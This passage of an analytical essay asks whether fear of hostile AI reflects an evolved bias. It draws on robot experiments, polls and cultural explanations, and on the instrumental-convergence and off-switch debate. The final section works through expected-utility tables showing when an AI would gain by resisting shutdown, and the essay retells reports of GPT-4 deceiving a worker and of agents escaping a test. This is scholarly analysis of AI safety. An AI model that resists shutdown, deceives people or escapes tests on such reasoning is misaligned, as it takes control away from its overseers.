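| NAO | Outperforms humans | 4.25 | 3.65 |
| NAO | No comparison with humans | 4.49 | 3.74 |

The android seemed more threatening than NAO only when viewers heard that the robots could outperform people. The gap was then about half a standard deviation on each scale, which psychologists usually consider a medium-sized effect. But the combination of appearance and ability explained only about 2% of the variation in people's answers.

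The evidence therefore only partly supports the Quillette essay's idea that fear rises with a machine's apparent capability. Superior ability made the android more threatening but made no significant difference for NAO. Participants probably didn't doubt NAO's ability, because 85 people in a pilot study had judged the two robots about equally capable. Yogeeswaran and colleagues suggest that people may assume a robot that is obviously a machine is under human control. They also suggest that participants may have been reacting to films they knew about androids fighting humans.

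In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) showed Americans a video of robots performing various tasks. They presented the robots either as autonomous and able to disregard human commands, or as able only to follow them. People who saw the autonomous robots considered robots in general a greater threat, both to jobs, resources and safety and to human identity. They also liked robots less and were more opposed to robotics research. The perceived threat to jobs, resources and safety often explained these attitudes better than the perceived threat to identity did.

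The conditional version of the evolutionary argument predicts this, but viewers had just learned that the robots could ignore orders, which is a reason for concern regardless of evolutionary history. A high score also does not necessarily show that someone expects hostility, since one of the statements was only that the increasing use of robots is causing more job losses.

The threat to identity has even less to do with fear of attack. IEEE Spectrum's *Nobody Wants Social Robots That Look Like Humans* describes the hypothesis that robots built to resemble people threaten humans' distinctiveness as a category. Someone may feel that such a robot makes being human less special without expecting it to hurt her.

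People can also see a machine as a teammate. In an experiment that Nass, B. J. Fogg and Youngme Moon published in 1996, some participants learned that they and a computer were a team and would be evaluated together. They saw the computer as more like themselves, found its information friendlier and were more open to its influence than participants who were not teamed with it. This suggests that people do not automatically see machines as a rival group, since a shared task can be enough to make an ordinary desktop computer seem like a teammate.

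### Iris Berent's rival explanation

The psychologist Iris Berent, who wrote the Los Angeles Times op-ed on fear of robots, bases her explanation of the fear on the claim that people are intuitive dualists, who feel that minds are separate from matter, whatever they know about brains. A voice assistant such as Siri or a robot vacuum cleaner such as Roomba conflicts with this intuition because it shows signs of thinking but is made of metal and plastic. Her explanation does not mention predators or enemies.

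Berent argues that people can't tolerate the conflict for long. Accepting that matter can think would mean giving up a deep belief, so they credit the machine with an immaterial mind of its own. The mixture of mind and matter also frightens them. People confuse being frightened with being menaced, so they project their fear onto the machine and see it as rebellious. Berent's examples are much older than computers. The golem of Jewish legend, a clay figure, came to life and rebelled, and so did the monster in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*.

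The last step, from fearing something to believing it is hostile, is the most doubtful. Someone frightened on a steep staircase does not conclude that the stairs intend to harm her. Berent could reply that people attribute hostility only to things that seem to have minds, but they don't always do so even then. A viewer might find Kaspar's robotic face creepy and still think the robot is harmless.

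Berent attributes the fear of machines to a conflict between mind and matter, so even a weak and obedient machine should frighten people if it seems to think. According to the threat explanations, the fear comes from an evolved wariness of rivals and should depend on whether the machine is powerful, independent or in competition with people. Berent's own example of the Roomba fits the threat explanations better, because a Roomba is semi-autonomous but many owners name theirs and few fear it.

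The experiments on feeling fit Berent's explanation better than a threat explanation. Hunger and fear don't make a computer more dangerous, so a threat explanation gives little reason for people to find them unnerving. A clash with basic expectations about machines would explain the reaction. But this support is only partial, because Berent's explanation is about machines that think. Gray and Wegner found that people were disturbed by a computer that could feel, but found one that planned ahead hardly more unnerving than an ordinary computer.

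Berent's idea of projection also implies that the machines people find most disturbing should seem the most threatening. A feeling machine should then seem more threatening than an independent one, but in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* the independent AI had the stronger effect on perceived threat. Projection may explain why machines seem eerie, while competition and control explain why they seem threatening. A more direct test would measure how strongly people separate mind from matter. If Berent is right, stronger dualists should be more afraid of the same robot, even if it is weak and competes with nobody.

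### Following, obeying and loving machines

People sometimes rely on a machine in an apparent emergency, when they should hesitate if they assume by default that it is hostile. In 2016 the roboticist Paul Robinette and colleagues reported an experiment in which a robot guided people to a meeting room, making obvious navigation mistakes on the way for half of them. Artificial smoke then filled the corridor and an alarm sounded. The robot pointed towards an exit that the participants had not used, and all 26 followed its direction, although they could have left the way they came in.

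Some of the same researchers later wrote, in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), that people in emergencies tend to follow the robot regardless of its earlier mistakes. This is hard to reconcile with an expectation of hostility, especially given the smoke detector principle. The participants knew another way out, so ignoring the robot would have lost them almost nothing, while following a hostile robot through smoke could be fatal. Even a slight suspicion should have led some of them to leave by the door they knew.

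The participants may not have seen the robot as an agent. Perhaps they thought of it as a moving exit sign, or trusted the university to have installed a reliable one. If so, the third premise did not hold for them. If they did see the robot as a guide with a purpose, the premise held, but they expected the guide to help. Neither explanation fits an automatic fear of hostile machines, although participants may also have guessed that the fire was not real.

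People also defer to machines when deciding who is an enemy. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had participants identify people in images as enemy combatants or civilians and decide whether to kill them in a simulation. A robot then randomly agreed or disagreed, and participants changed their minds in most cases where it disagreed. The effect was the same whether the robot was in the room or on a screen. In a second experiment, participants trusted the most humanlike robot slightly more than the least humanlike one.

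Humanlike features can make people trust a machine more. Waytz, Joy Heafner and Epley put people in a simulator of a self-driving car and gave the car a name and a human voice for some of them. Those people trusted it more than people whose car drove itself in the same way without a name or a voice. If seeing a machine as an agent led to fear, these features should have reduced trust.

A machine that resists being switched off may seem like an agent without seeming hostile. The Next Web's *People are less likely to turn a robot off if it asks* (2018) reports on a German experiment in which researchers asked participants to switch off a small robot. The robot begged some of them not to. Of the 43 people who heard this, 13 left it on, and the others took longer to switch it off than people whose robot had not objected. Seeing the robot as a threat would have given them a reason to act faster,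 but they apparently felt sorry for it or thought they should respect its wishes.

Many people go further and become attached to chatbots. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* cites studies of people who formed relationships with ChatGPT or with Replika, an AI companion app. When OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained of losing a friend that the company soon restored the old model for paying customers. A four-week trial with 981 people, published the same year, found that those who used a chatbot more each day were also lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. This fits the idea that loneliness encourages people to see minds in machines, although heavy use might also have made them lonelier.

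These users clearly see the chatbot as an agent, and it is unlike any agent their ancestors met. According to the second premise, they should find it dangerous. They are not a random sample, since people who distrust chatbots rarely seek their company, but there are enough of them to show that perceiving an unfamiliar mind can lead to affection as easily as to fear.

*People are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* presents nine studies in which participants did not want machines to make moral decisions, partly because they thought machines lack a complete mind. This is almost the opposite of the evolutionary argument, which begins with people seeing AI as an agent. For example, a patient who doesn't want a computer to decide whether she should have a risky operation may worry that it cannot understand what the decision means to her. If so, she distrusts it because she sees too little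 of a mind in it, and the evolutionary argument does not explain her distrust.

Someone who confides in a chatbot every evening may still expect a much more powerful AI to turn against humanity. She must have got that expectation from a source such as a film, a news report or an argument about what future systems will do, rather than from an automatic reaction to the chatbot.

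## Surveys, stories and cultural explanations

Someone who likes chatbots may still expect a future AI to turn on people, and polls give some idea of how many people expect this. According to the fourth premise of the evolutionary argument, people expect hostility from AI "whatever the evidence". If so, the expectation should be widespread and should change little with the news. Many Americans worry that AI could end humanity, but more worry about jobs or about what other people will do with AI. Within five years, Democrats have also overtaken Republicans in their concern about AI, a change far too fast for an inherited bias to explain fully.

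### How many people expect AI to turn on them

Pollsters rarely ask whether AI will be hostile. They usually ask about human extinction. An indifferent AI could also cause extinction, and so could a person who used AI to make a weapon.

The answers depend heavily on the wording. YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,112 American citizens at the end of June 2025. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended on 3 June 2026. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll of 2,064 adults that ran from 13 to 15 September. Quinnipiac University Poll released *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults, on 30 September. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers another national poll of adults, conducted in October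 for ABC News and the Washington Post.

| Source | What respondents said about AI | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Very or somewhat concerned that future systems could threaten human survival | 73% |
| The Blaze | It will almost certainly destroy humanity, or there is a significant or moderate risk of this | 63% |
| YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned that it will cause the end of the human race | 43% |
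| The Pulse of NH | Its growth brings a "high risk" of human extinction | 33% |
| Jain | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of it | 27% |

The 73% and 33% come from polls released within weeks of each other, so most of the gap is probably due to wording. People can be very concerned about extinction and still think it very unlikely. Questions about likelihood better measure what people expect, and only 17% of Politico's respondents thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

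A few pollsters have asked about AI acting on its own. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll of 2,051 adults in mid-September, most people worried that AI models would act on their own and harm people, but even more people worried that humans would use the models to do harm. When Quinnipiac asked which of the two concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. So perhaps a third of Americans worry more about something like a hostile AI, although an autonomous agent could also do harm by mistake.

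Some survey questions don't separate people misusing AI from AI causing harm on its own. Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) asked 2,000 adults in September 2025 whether AI could be "used in ways that are dangerous", such as developing weapons or blackmailing users. The 63% who answered yes may have been thinking of terrorists, or of a chatbot that blackmails people on its own initiative.

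### Jobs, deepfakes and what people mention first

More people worry about ordinary harms than about extinction. In the 2025 YouGov survey, 63% were very concerned about deepfakes (faked video and audio), but 16% about the end of the human race. In the October 2026 poll that The Pulse of NH reports, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, about twice as many as saw a high risk of extinction. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025.

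All these questions name a danger and then ask about it, so they may create some of the worry they measure. In April 2023, for example, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about AI ending the human race, and 46% were at least somewhat concerned. That same month, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 adults to pick the most likely of five threats to humanity, and an estimated 4% picked AI.

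Unprompted worry is harder to measure. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to end humanity but did not list it as one of the two. YouGov also used an AI interviewer to hold open conversations with Americans about AI. Many brought up misuse, including self-harm, violence and crime, which was the most emotionally charged topic of the interviews.

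In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, said his main concern was that self-driving trucks would take his job. He then mentioned *The Terminator*, in which, as he recalled it, robots "came back and killed everybody", and said people relate to that.

A fear can be strong without being constantly on someone's mind. People don't go through the day thinking about snakes, for example, but still jump when they see one. A defender of the evolutionary argument could say the same about hostile AI. But the fourth premise is about what people expect, and most people seem to expect a less dramatic kind of harm.

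### Parties and countries

Concern about AI has changed considerably in a few years. According to Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026), the share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was 52% again in June 2026. This view was more common among Republicans than Democrats in 2021 (45% to 31%), but by 2026 it was more common among Democrats (56% to 49%).

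The same thing has happened with worry about extinction. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were worried rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Evolution can't explain a change among liberals over three years. They may have responded to new evidence, or to politicians they trust, while conservatives heard President Trump call the warnings a "hoax".

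Countries differ even more than parties do. In a 2024 study, Mengchen Dong and colleagues asked 10,000 people in 20 countries how much they would fear AI in six jobs, including judge, doctor and journalist. Average fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China. In 2025 Pew asked people in 25 countries its question about concern and excitement. About half of Americans and Italians were more concerned than excited, but only 16% of South Koreans were.

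People could share an evolved bias and still differ in how much they fear AI. People everywhere inherit the ability to tan, but how tanned they are depends on how much sun they get. Similarly, people could inherit a readiness to fear powerful strangers and learn from their culture whether AI is one. Seligman's theory of prepared fear also combines an inherited readiness with learning.

This defence is reasonable, but if culture sets the level of fear, evolution does not explain why Americans are so much more worried than South Koreans. And if the bias is compatible with any level of fear, the surveys cannot be evidence for it.

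A defender could instead predict that people in every country fear the same features of AI, such as power or independence, even if some countries fear AI more overall. Dong and colleagues did find some such agreement, since people in nearly every country feared AI judges most. But the researchers attributed fear of AI in a job to a mismatch between the human qualities people thought the job needed and those they thought AI could have. Someone can fear an AI judge because they think a machine can't be fair, without expecting it to be hostile.

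Clearer Thinking compared 16 concerns about AI and found that demographic characteristics explained only 8% of the variation in how concerned people were. This would also fit a universal bias, but films could explain it too, because people of every age and background have seen the same ones.

### Stories about creations that rebel

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study how people imagine AI, have traced stories about intelligent machines back almost 3,000 years. Some of the oldest machines do not rebel. In the *Iliad*, golden maidservants who can think and speak help the god Hephaestus walk. The golem and Frankenstein's monster, which Iris Berent uses as examples, belong to a later tradition in which the creation turns on its maker. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, first performed in 1921, introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labour. Its robots are artificial workers that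 a company sells around the world until they revolt and kill almost everyone.

In 2019 Cave and Dihal published a survey of 300 works of fiction and non-fiction that matched common hopes for AI with common fears. They paired the hope that machines will give people power over others with the fear that the machines will rise up. The hope and the fear are linked because the ideal servant would be clever enough to do anything yet never object. Slave owners likewise feared that the people they enslaved would rise up. This link could explain why people imagine a rebellion in particular, which a history of living with predators does not explain.

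Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, explain how such stories might distort people's judgement. They compare Skynet, the military network in the *Terminator* films, to the Siberian tiger, and climate change to the endangered sandy blind mole-rat, which the public cares about less. They borrow the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have a "finite pool of worry" to argue that those who worry too much about Skynet will worry too little about the climate.

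Agar and Vilaça also distinguish between two causes of increased worry. An "intrinsic" cause is new evidence about the threat, such as a scientific report. An "extrinsic" cause, such as a film with good actors, increases worry without providing any evidence. They accept that ChatGPT's abilities were an intrinsic reason to worry a bit more about AI, but suspect that some of the increase was extrinsic, though they do not estimate how much. Despite films such as The Terminator, YouGov found in 2023 that at least four other possible causes of extinction each concerned more Americans than AI did.

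Stories might also explain some differences between countries. Writers on Japanese attitudes to robots often mention Astro Boy, a heroic robot child who first appeared in comics in the early 1950s, and Dong and colleagues found little fear of AI in Japan. But fear was also low in Turkey and China, where Astro Boy is a less obvious explanation. A careful test would have to compare people who know different stories but live in otherwise similar conditions.

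The cultural explanation also leaves open why audiences like these stories. Studios have made six *Terminator* films because people paid to see them, and an evolutionary psychologist would say the films appeal to an evolved fear of enemies. That may be right, but people also pay to see romances and comedies, so a film's success doesn't by itself establish an evolved fear.

### Corporations, imagined and real

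The science fiction writer Ted Chiang thinks people who imagine a ruthless AI are describing a corporation. In a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, he discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and covers the world in strawberry fields. Chiang observed that technology companies already behave like this, pursuing growth and market share whatever happens to anyone else. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives her version of his argument in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* She says a big corporation has the single goal of increasing shareholder value, and people model their "AI fantasies" on it.

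Chiang's argument fits the strawberry picker well, because the picker harms people without hating them, as a polluting factory does. It fits Skynet less well, because Skynet sees people as its enemies. His argument is also mainly about what entrepreneurs imagine. Nick Bostrom reached a similar conclusion by reasoning about what an AI would need to achieve almost any goal, and people can judge that reasoning without having a corporation in mind.

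The public may be worried about real corporations. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A CBS News (2026) survey in May found that large majorities thought companies were promoting AI to gain power and to replace workers. People with these opinions could expect AI to be used against them even without an inherited fear of strangers.

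Amanda Gefter, who wrote the Quanta essay in April 2026, argues that frightening stories also help to sell AI. Her main example is the historian Yuval Noah Harari's story about GPT-4, in which the model claimed to have poor eyesight to persuade a human worker to help it with a test meant to keep out bots. The model did invent the excuse, but researchers had told it to hire someone and to use a false name. OpenAI's published account left out their prompts, and Harari's retelling made it seem that the model had planned everything itself. Gefter calls such stories "the best advertising money can't buy" and suggests that companies publish them because a machine that can scheme sounds powerful.

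The example supports her claim that a company's account made its model seem more cunning than it was. It is weaker evidence of a motive, since companies can leave out details for many reasons. If the stories were advertising, they would also have had some damaging side effects for the companies. By September 2026, 86% of the Americans in the Quinnipiac poll wanted AI companies to be required to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and leaders of the companies were calling for a slowdown. The stories could still impress investors and business customers while alarming everyone else. The advertising claim also cannot explain where the fear began, because *R.U.R.* is almost a century older than OpenAI.

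### Why warnings spread

Some researchers combine evolution and culture, arguing that natural selection made people readier to believe and repeat warnings in general, and that this helps frightening ideas about AI spread, as it does rumours about food or medicine. In 2014 Daniel Fessler and colleagues reported that Americans found statements about hazards more believable than statements about benefits. They explained this by error management, since ignoring a true warning usually does more harm than believing a false one.

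People who pass on warnings may also gain respect. Pascal Boyer and Nora Parren reported in 2015 that people judged sources of information about threats more competent than sources of other information. If so, a commentator who predicts disaster may seem better informed than one who predicts a good outcome, before anyone knows who is right.

Researchers use transmission chains to study how information spreads. Each person retells what the previous one told them, as in the game of telephone. In a 2017 study by Keely Bebbington and colleagues, 368 people passed on a story in chains of four. The story included good, bad and ambiguous events. The bad events survived more often than the good ones, and people tended to retell the ambiguous ones as bad.

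Small preferences can have large effects over many retellings. Suppose each listener has a 60% chance of repeating a warning and a 50% chance of repeating a reassurance. The warning is only 1.2 times as likely to survive one retelling, but about six times as likely to survive ten (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2). A culture could end up with far more frightening stories about AI than comforting ones even if each person were only slightly biased.

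Retelling does not always make people more afraid, however. In 2015 Mehdi Moussaïd and colleagues gave people information about the benefits and harms of a controversial antibacterial chemical and had them pass it along chains of ten people. Most of the details were soon lost or distorted, but each speaker's opinion of the risk survived better, because people changed the message to fit what they already thought. The same process could amplify alarm about AI in the United States and calm in South Korea, so it explains differences between countries more easily than a fixed fear does.

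This approach is more plausible than a special fear of AI, but it makes the second and third premises of the evolutionary argument unnecessary. If people are readier to believe warnings about anything, they don't have to see AI as an agent, and it doesn't matter whether their ancestors fought other groups. The approach also doesn't imply that people will expect hostility rather than, say, unemployment.

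Fessler, Anne Pisor and Colin Holbrook reported in 2017 that more conservative people were more inclined to believe statements about hazards. If that tendency determined who worries about AI, Republicans should be more worried than Democrats. They were in 2021 but no longer are.

### News, experts and a fair test

The simplest explanation is that people worry about AI because of what they hear about it. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and hacked another company, and in September an Anthropic researcher resigned over the danger of extinction. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that another Anthropic scientist, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Anyone who believes him has a reason to worry about AI, with or without an evolved tendency to fear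 it.

In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that The Straits Times describes, 69% had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. But opinions of AI seem to have changed little. The share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, which could be sampling error. Birnbaum (2026), in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*, reports that 55% of Quinnipiac's respondents in March expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In September it was 53%. These questions are about AI's effects in general, so people could have become more afraid of a rogue AI without changing their answers.

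Worry also doesn't simply follow AI's abilities. In YouGov's polls, the share of people concerned about AI causing the end of the human race fell from 46% in April 2023 to 37% in March 2025, although AI systems became much more capable in that time. It then rose to 43% in three months. These changes are hard to reconcile with an expectation that persists "whatever the evidence", but they don't show that people weigh the evidence well.

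The explanations are compatible, and several are probably partly right. Researchers could find out how much each contributes by looking for results that only it predicts.

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Evolved suspicion of strangers | People in every country fear the same features of AI, and overreact to warnings about agents more than to warnings about lifeless hazards |
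| Stories about rebellion | Fear depends on which stories people know, even when they know equally much about real AI |
| AI as a corporation | People fear the same system less when no profit-seeking company runs it |
| Advertising | Companies' frightening accounts make customers and investors think more highly of their products |
| Readiness to believe warnings | People overreact to warnings about chemicals or bridges as much as to warnings about AI |
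| Incidents and expert opinion | Good and bad news of equal weight change people's minds equally |

Existing polls cannot settle this. Our World in Data points out that long-run, comparable data on opinions about AI are rare, and most surveys record a single moment. Pollsters would need to follow the same people for years, in several countries, and ask separately about malice, indifference and misuse.

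An experiment would be quicker. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20% chance that a new AI system will try to harm people. She reads a report that is three times as likely to appear if the system is dangerous as if it is safe, so by Bayes' rule she should raise her estimate to about 43%. She then reads a second report that is three times as likely to appear if the system is safe, which should bring her back to 20%. If people who read both reports, in either order, usually end up well above where they started, they are giving too much weight to bad news. Researchers could then repeat the experiment with a dam that might burst. If people overreact just as much to the dam, their bias is not specific to strangers or enemies.

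## Whether AI systems lack survival drives

Surveys and experiments can show what people expect of AI, but not whether they are right. To show that expecting hostility is wrong, the evolutionary argument relies on its fifth premise, that AI lacks the drives that made predators and rival groups dangerous. The most important of these is a survival drive, a disposition to preserve oneself across situations, regardless of the current task. AI systems have no evolutionary history to give them this drive. But a system could resist being switched off for other reasons, and whether it would depends largely on its goals.

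### Intelligence without an evolved instinct

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), LeCun and Zador argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in primate history, when intelligence helped individuals gain status and reproduce. They compare intelligence to horns or sharp claws, which are tools and do not make an animal want to fight. Animals try to survive because natural selection built that goal into their nervous systems. AI never went through natural selection, so LeCun and Zador conclude that its intelligence can serve "whatever goals we set for it".

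LeCun and Zador support this with examples of other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight because only the strongest can mate. Female orangutans do not seek dominance either. The females are presumably about as intelligent as the males, so something other than intelligence must explain the fighting, and LeCun and Zador suggest testosterone.

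In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker makes the same distinction more generally: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." Intelligence is the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. In humans, natural selection bundled reasoning with goals such as beating rivals and amassing resources, which is why people find the two hard to separate.

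These arguments refute the idea that any sufficiently intelligent machine will want to rule. They are less effective against the idea that it will try to stay in operation, because animals that don't seek dominance still try to stay alive. Pinker has joked that women are an advanced form of intelligence that evolved without becoming conquerors. The philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes the joke in Human Progress and adds that women still have a strong instinct for self-preservation.

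The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argues in Quanta Magazine that a machine would care about surviving only if its existence were precarious and its own activity kept it going. A living cell has to take in food from its surroundings while keeping itself separate from them, and it constantly adjusts its membrane to do both. Conditions can be good or bad for the cell because it will fall apart if it responds badly. A language model's existence doesn't depend on its responses in this way, since the model stays the same even when it gives a wrong answer.

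Di Paolo thinks people could in principle build a machine with a stake in surviving. He imagines a robot whose skills fade unless it practises them, but practising can make it overheat. Such a robot might put off work that endangered it, and he doubts anyone could send it to Mars.

On this view, a system cannot work out self-preservation as a subgoal of its task, because it would first have to care about existing. That may be right about caring, but a system does not have to care about existing to protect itself. A chess program defends its king only because checkmate would end the game, and nothing happens to the program if it loses. A system with a task in the wider world could protect its own operation in the same way.

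### Self-preservation as a means to an end

Critics of LeCun, Zador and Pinker usually accept that machines have no instinct to survive. They rely instead on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals (goals pursued for their own sake) would share some subgoals, such as staying in operation. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced systems would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and guard their goals against modification. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning only that they will be present unless designers counteract them, so an AI could have such a drive without having an instinct to survive.

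Bostrom developed the argument in 2012. In a passage that *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes, he says that even agents with no intrinsic concern for survival would often care about it to some degree, because they have to survive to achieve their goals. The AI researcher Stuart Russell's version is that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told Quanta Magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals will realise that it needs to survive.

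A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose a system's only goal is to finish a task worth 100 units, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off first. If it does nothing about this, it can expect 90 units on average. If it can reliably prevent the shutdown at a cost of 2 units, it can expect 98, so it should. In general, if the task is worth V, the probability of shutdown is p and prevention costs c, resisting pays whenever:

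p × V > c

Nesse's impala follows the same rule, but it runs because natural selection made it fearful, whereas the system only has to compare 98 with 90. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) explains that the incentive comes from maximising expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities), not from a built-in instinct.

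The answer can change if the goal includes more than the task. For example, if the system counts resisting shutdown as a loss of 20 units, resisting yields only 78, so it should let people switch it off.

| Goal | Chance of shutdown | Resisting yields | Complying yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish a task worth 100 | 10% | 98 | 90 |
| Finish a task worth 100, with a penalty of 20 for resisting | 10% | 78 | 90 |
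| Finish a task worth 100, with a penalty of 20 for resisting | 30% | 78 | 70 |
| Finish a task worth 1,000, with a penalty of 20 for resisting | 10% | 978 | 900 |
| Finish a task worth 100, which counts for nothing if someone tries to stop it | 10% | 88 | 90 |

A fixed penalty no longer deters resistance if shutdown becomes likely enough or the task valuable enough. The goal in the last row is more reliable. Under that goal, resisting always loses 2 units, because it only lets the system do work that no longer counts.

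The calculation supports LeCun and Zador's claim that an AI's behaviour depends on its goals. But it also shows that a system without a survival drive may still resist being switched off, as the first system in the table does.

A system could resist shutdown without hostility, by arguing its case or saving a copy of itself, or it could attack the person at the switch. In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL 9000 learns that astronauts are planning to disconnect it and starts killing the crew. HAL is hostile in the strict sense, even if it would have left the crew alone without that threat. Instrumental reasons for staying on can therefore produce the kind of AI that is dismissed on evolutionary grounds, but only if harming people is an effective way to stay on and nothing in the system's goals outweighs the advantage.

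### What else an agent cares about

Several philosophers deny that an agent will try to stay on just because staying on would help it achieve a goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have many goals, including respect for what people want. Staying on might help a household robot finish the ironing but conflict with doing what its owner asks. If staying on would cause a catastrophe, an agent that cared at all about human welfare would have an even stronger reason not to resist shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar objection about power. The argument must show that power would be useful to an AI and also that the AI would care so little about the consequences that it would disempower humanity to get it.

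Formal results depend on similar assumptions. In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that, under six conditions, an agent will reliably prevent people from pressing its off button if it prefers the outcome it expects from staying on. One condition is that the agent judges tampering with the button only by its consequences. This condition no longer holds if the agent is penalized for resisting. Thorstad argues that an agent with some respect for human wishes would not meet it either, at least once someone had asked it to shut down. He compares such an agent to his dog, who would rather eat the disgusting things he finds on walks but drops them when asked.

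Thornley thinks it would be hard to train an agent to dislike tampering with its shutdown button, or to make one that always does what people want. Thorstad replies that an agent can disobey without causing a catastrophe. His dog does not always do what he wants, "but he will not eat me". But dogs are a favourable example, because people have bred them for thousands of years not to attack their owners.

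A request to stop can also give an agent useful information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a robot that tries to do what is good for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose a plan and let her decide. Suppose it thinks its plan has an 80% chance of benefiting her by 10 units and a 20% chance of harming her by 20. Acting at once would benefit her by 4 units on average (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20). If she knows whether the plan is good and stops the robot only when it isn't, letting her decide would benefit her by 8. The robot should therefore leave its off switch alone, even if there is no penalty for tampering, because it can learn from her decision whether the plan is good.

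This works only if her judgement is good enough, which in this example means being right at least two thirds of the time. If she is right only half the time, letting her decide is worth just 2 units, so the robot should act at once. If the robot is certain that its plan is good, it can learn nothing from her and should override her if there is any chance that she will stop it by mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that limiting a person's control is sometimes sensible, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not show the child an off switch.

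*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also found that, when the human is not perfectly rational, the robot will leave the off switch alone only if it is uncertain. An AI that is confident and wrong would therefore be especially hard to stop, because it would treat any attempt as a human mistake.

### Coffee, chess and conditional goals

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubts that intelligent agents behave as the instrumental argument assumes. If you ask someone to get you a cup of coffee, she says in Quanta Magazine, they don't try to accumulate all the resources in the world or do everything they can to avoid being stopped. But people do take modest steps to secure resources and avoid being stopped. A courier checks that her van has enough fuel only so that she can finish her deliveries, and she stops adding fuel once the tank is full.

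Under the formula, she stops because more fuel would barely improve her chances. She also has other goals, such as getting home for dinner. Mitchell is right that a useful subgoal does not have to become an obsession. *The Veto Variable* defends a version of instrumental convergence but concedes that we cannot make a prediction from the direction of an incentive without knowing its size.

The best answer to Mitchell is that preventing interference might be much easier for a machine than for a person. Suppose a cup of coffee is worth 5 units and there is a 1% chance that someone will interrupt the errand. A precaution is then worthwhile only if it takes less than 0.05 units' worth of effort. A person would seldom find one that easy, but a program might if it could disable its own off switch by changing one line of code.

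Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks what an observer could predict about an agent without knowing its final goals. He treats staying in operation as a kind of power and finds at least some truth in the claim that such an agent will seek power. But the claim often predicts little, because an observer who doesn't know the agent's goals cannot always tell which option would give it more power. The claim predicts more about an agent with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, so it is weaker as a prediction about an ordinary chatbot than about a vastly more powerful system.

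Mitchell also says that AI systems seem to have a survival instinct because they use language so well. Nobody worries that the video generator Sora will seize resources to make sure it can finish a video. Language may well affect how people see these systems, but the systems also differ in what they do. Sora makes a video and stops, whereas an AI agent may work for hours on a task that someone could interrupt.

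Boudry objects in Human Progress that the instrumental argument makes machines' goals too much like those of animals. Evolution gave people lasting goals that they carry across situations. A chess program, by contrast, tries to win only the current game and does not resist being switched off just before checkmate. Boudry thinks designers should always give AI systems conditional, time-bound goals, which apply only while the system is running and remain subject to further instructions. He suggests that they might also reduce the system's reward to zero for any resistance to shutdown. In the worked example, resisting would then lose 2 units, while complying would still yield 90.

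The chess program is a poor guide to how AI systems that understand their own situation would behave. It has information only about the board, not about plugs, so it does not resist being unplugged. *The Selfish Machine*, which Boudry wrote with the philosopher Simon Friederich, itself observes that chess programs lack "situational awareness", an understanding of what they are and how they interact with the world. It also says that developers will probably have strong incentives to build systems with this awareness.

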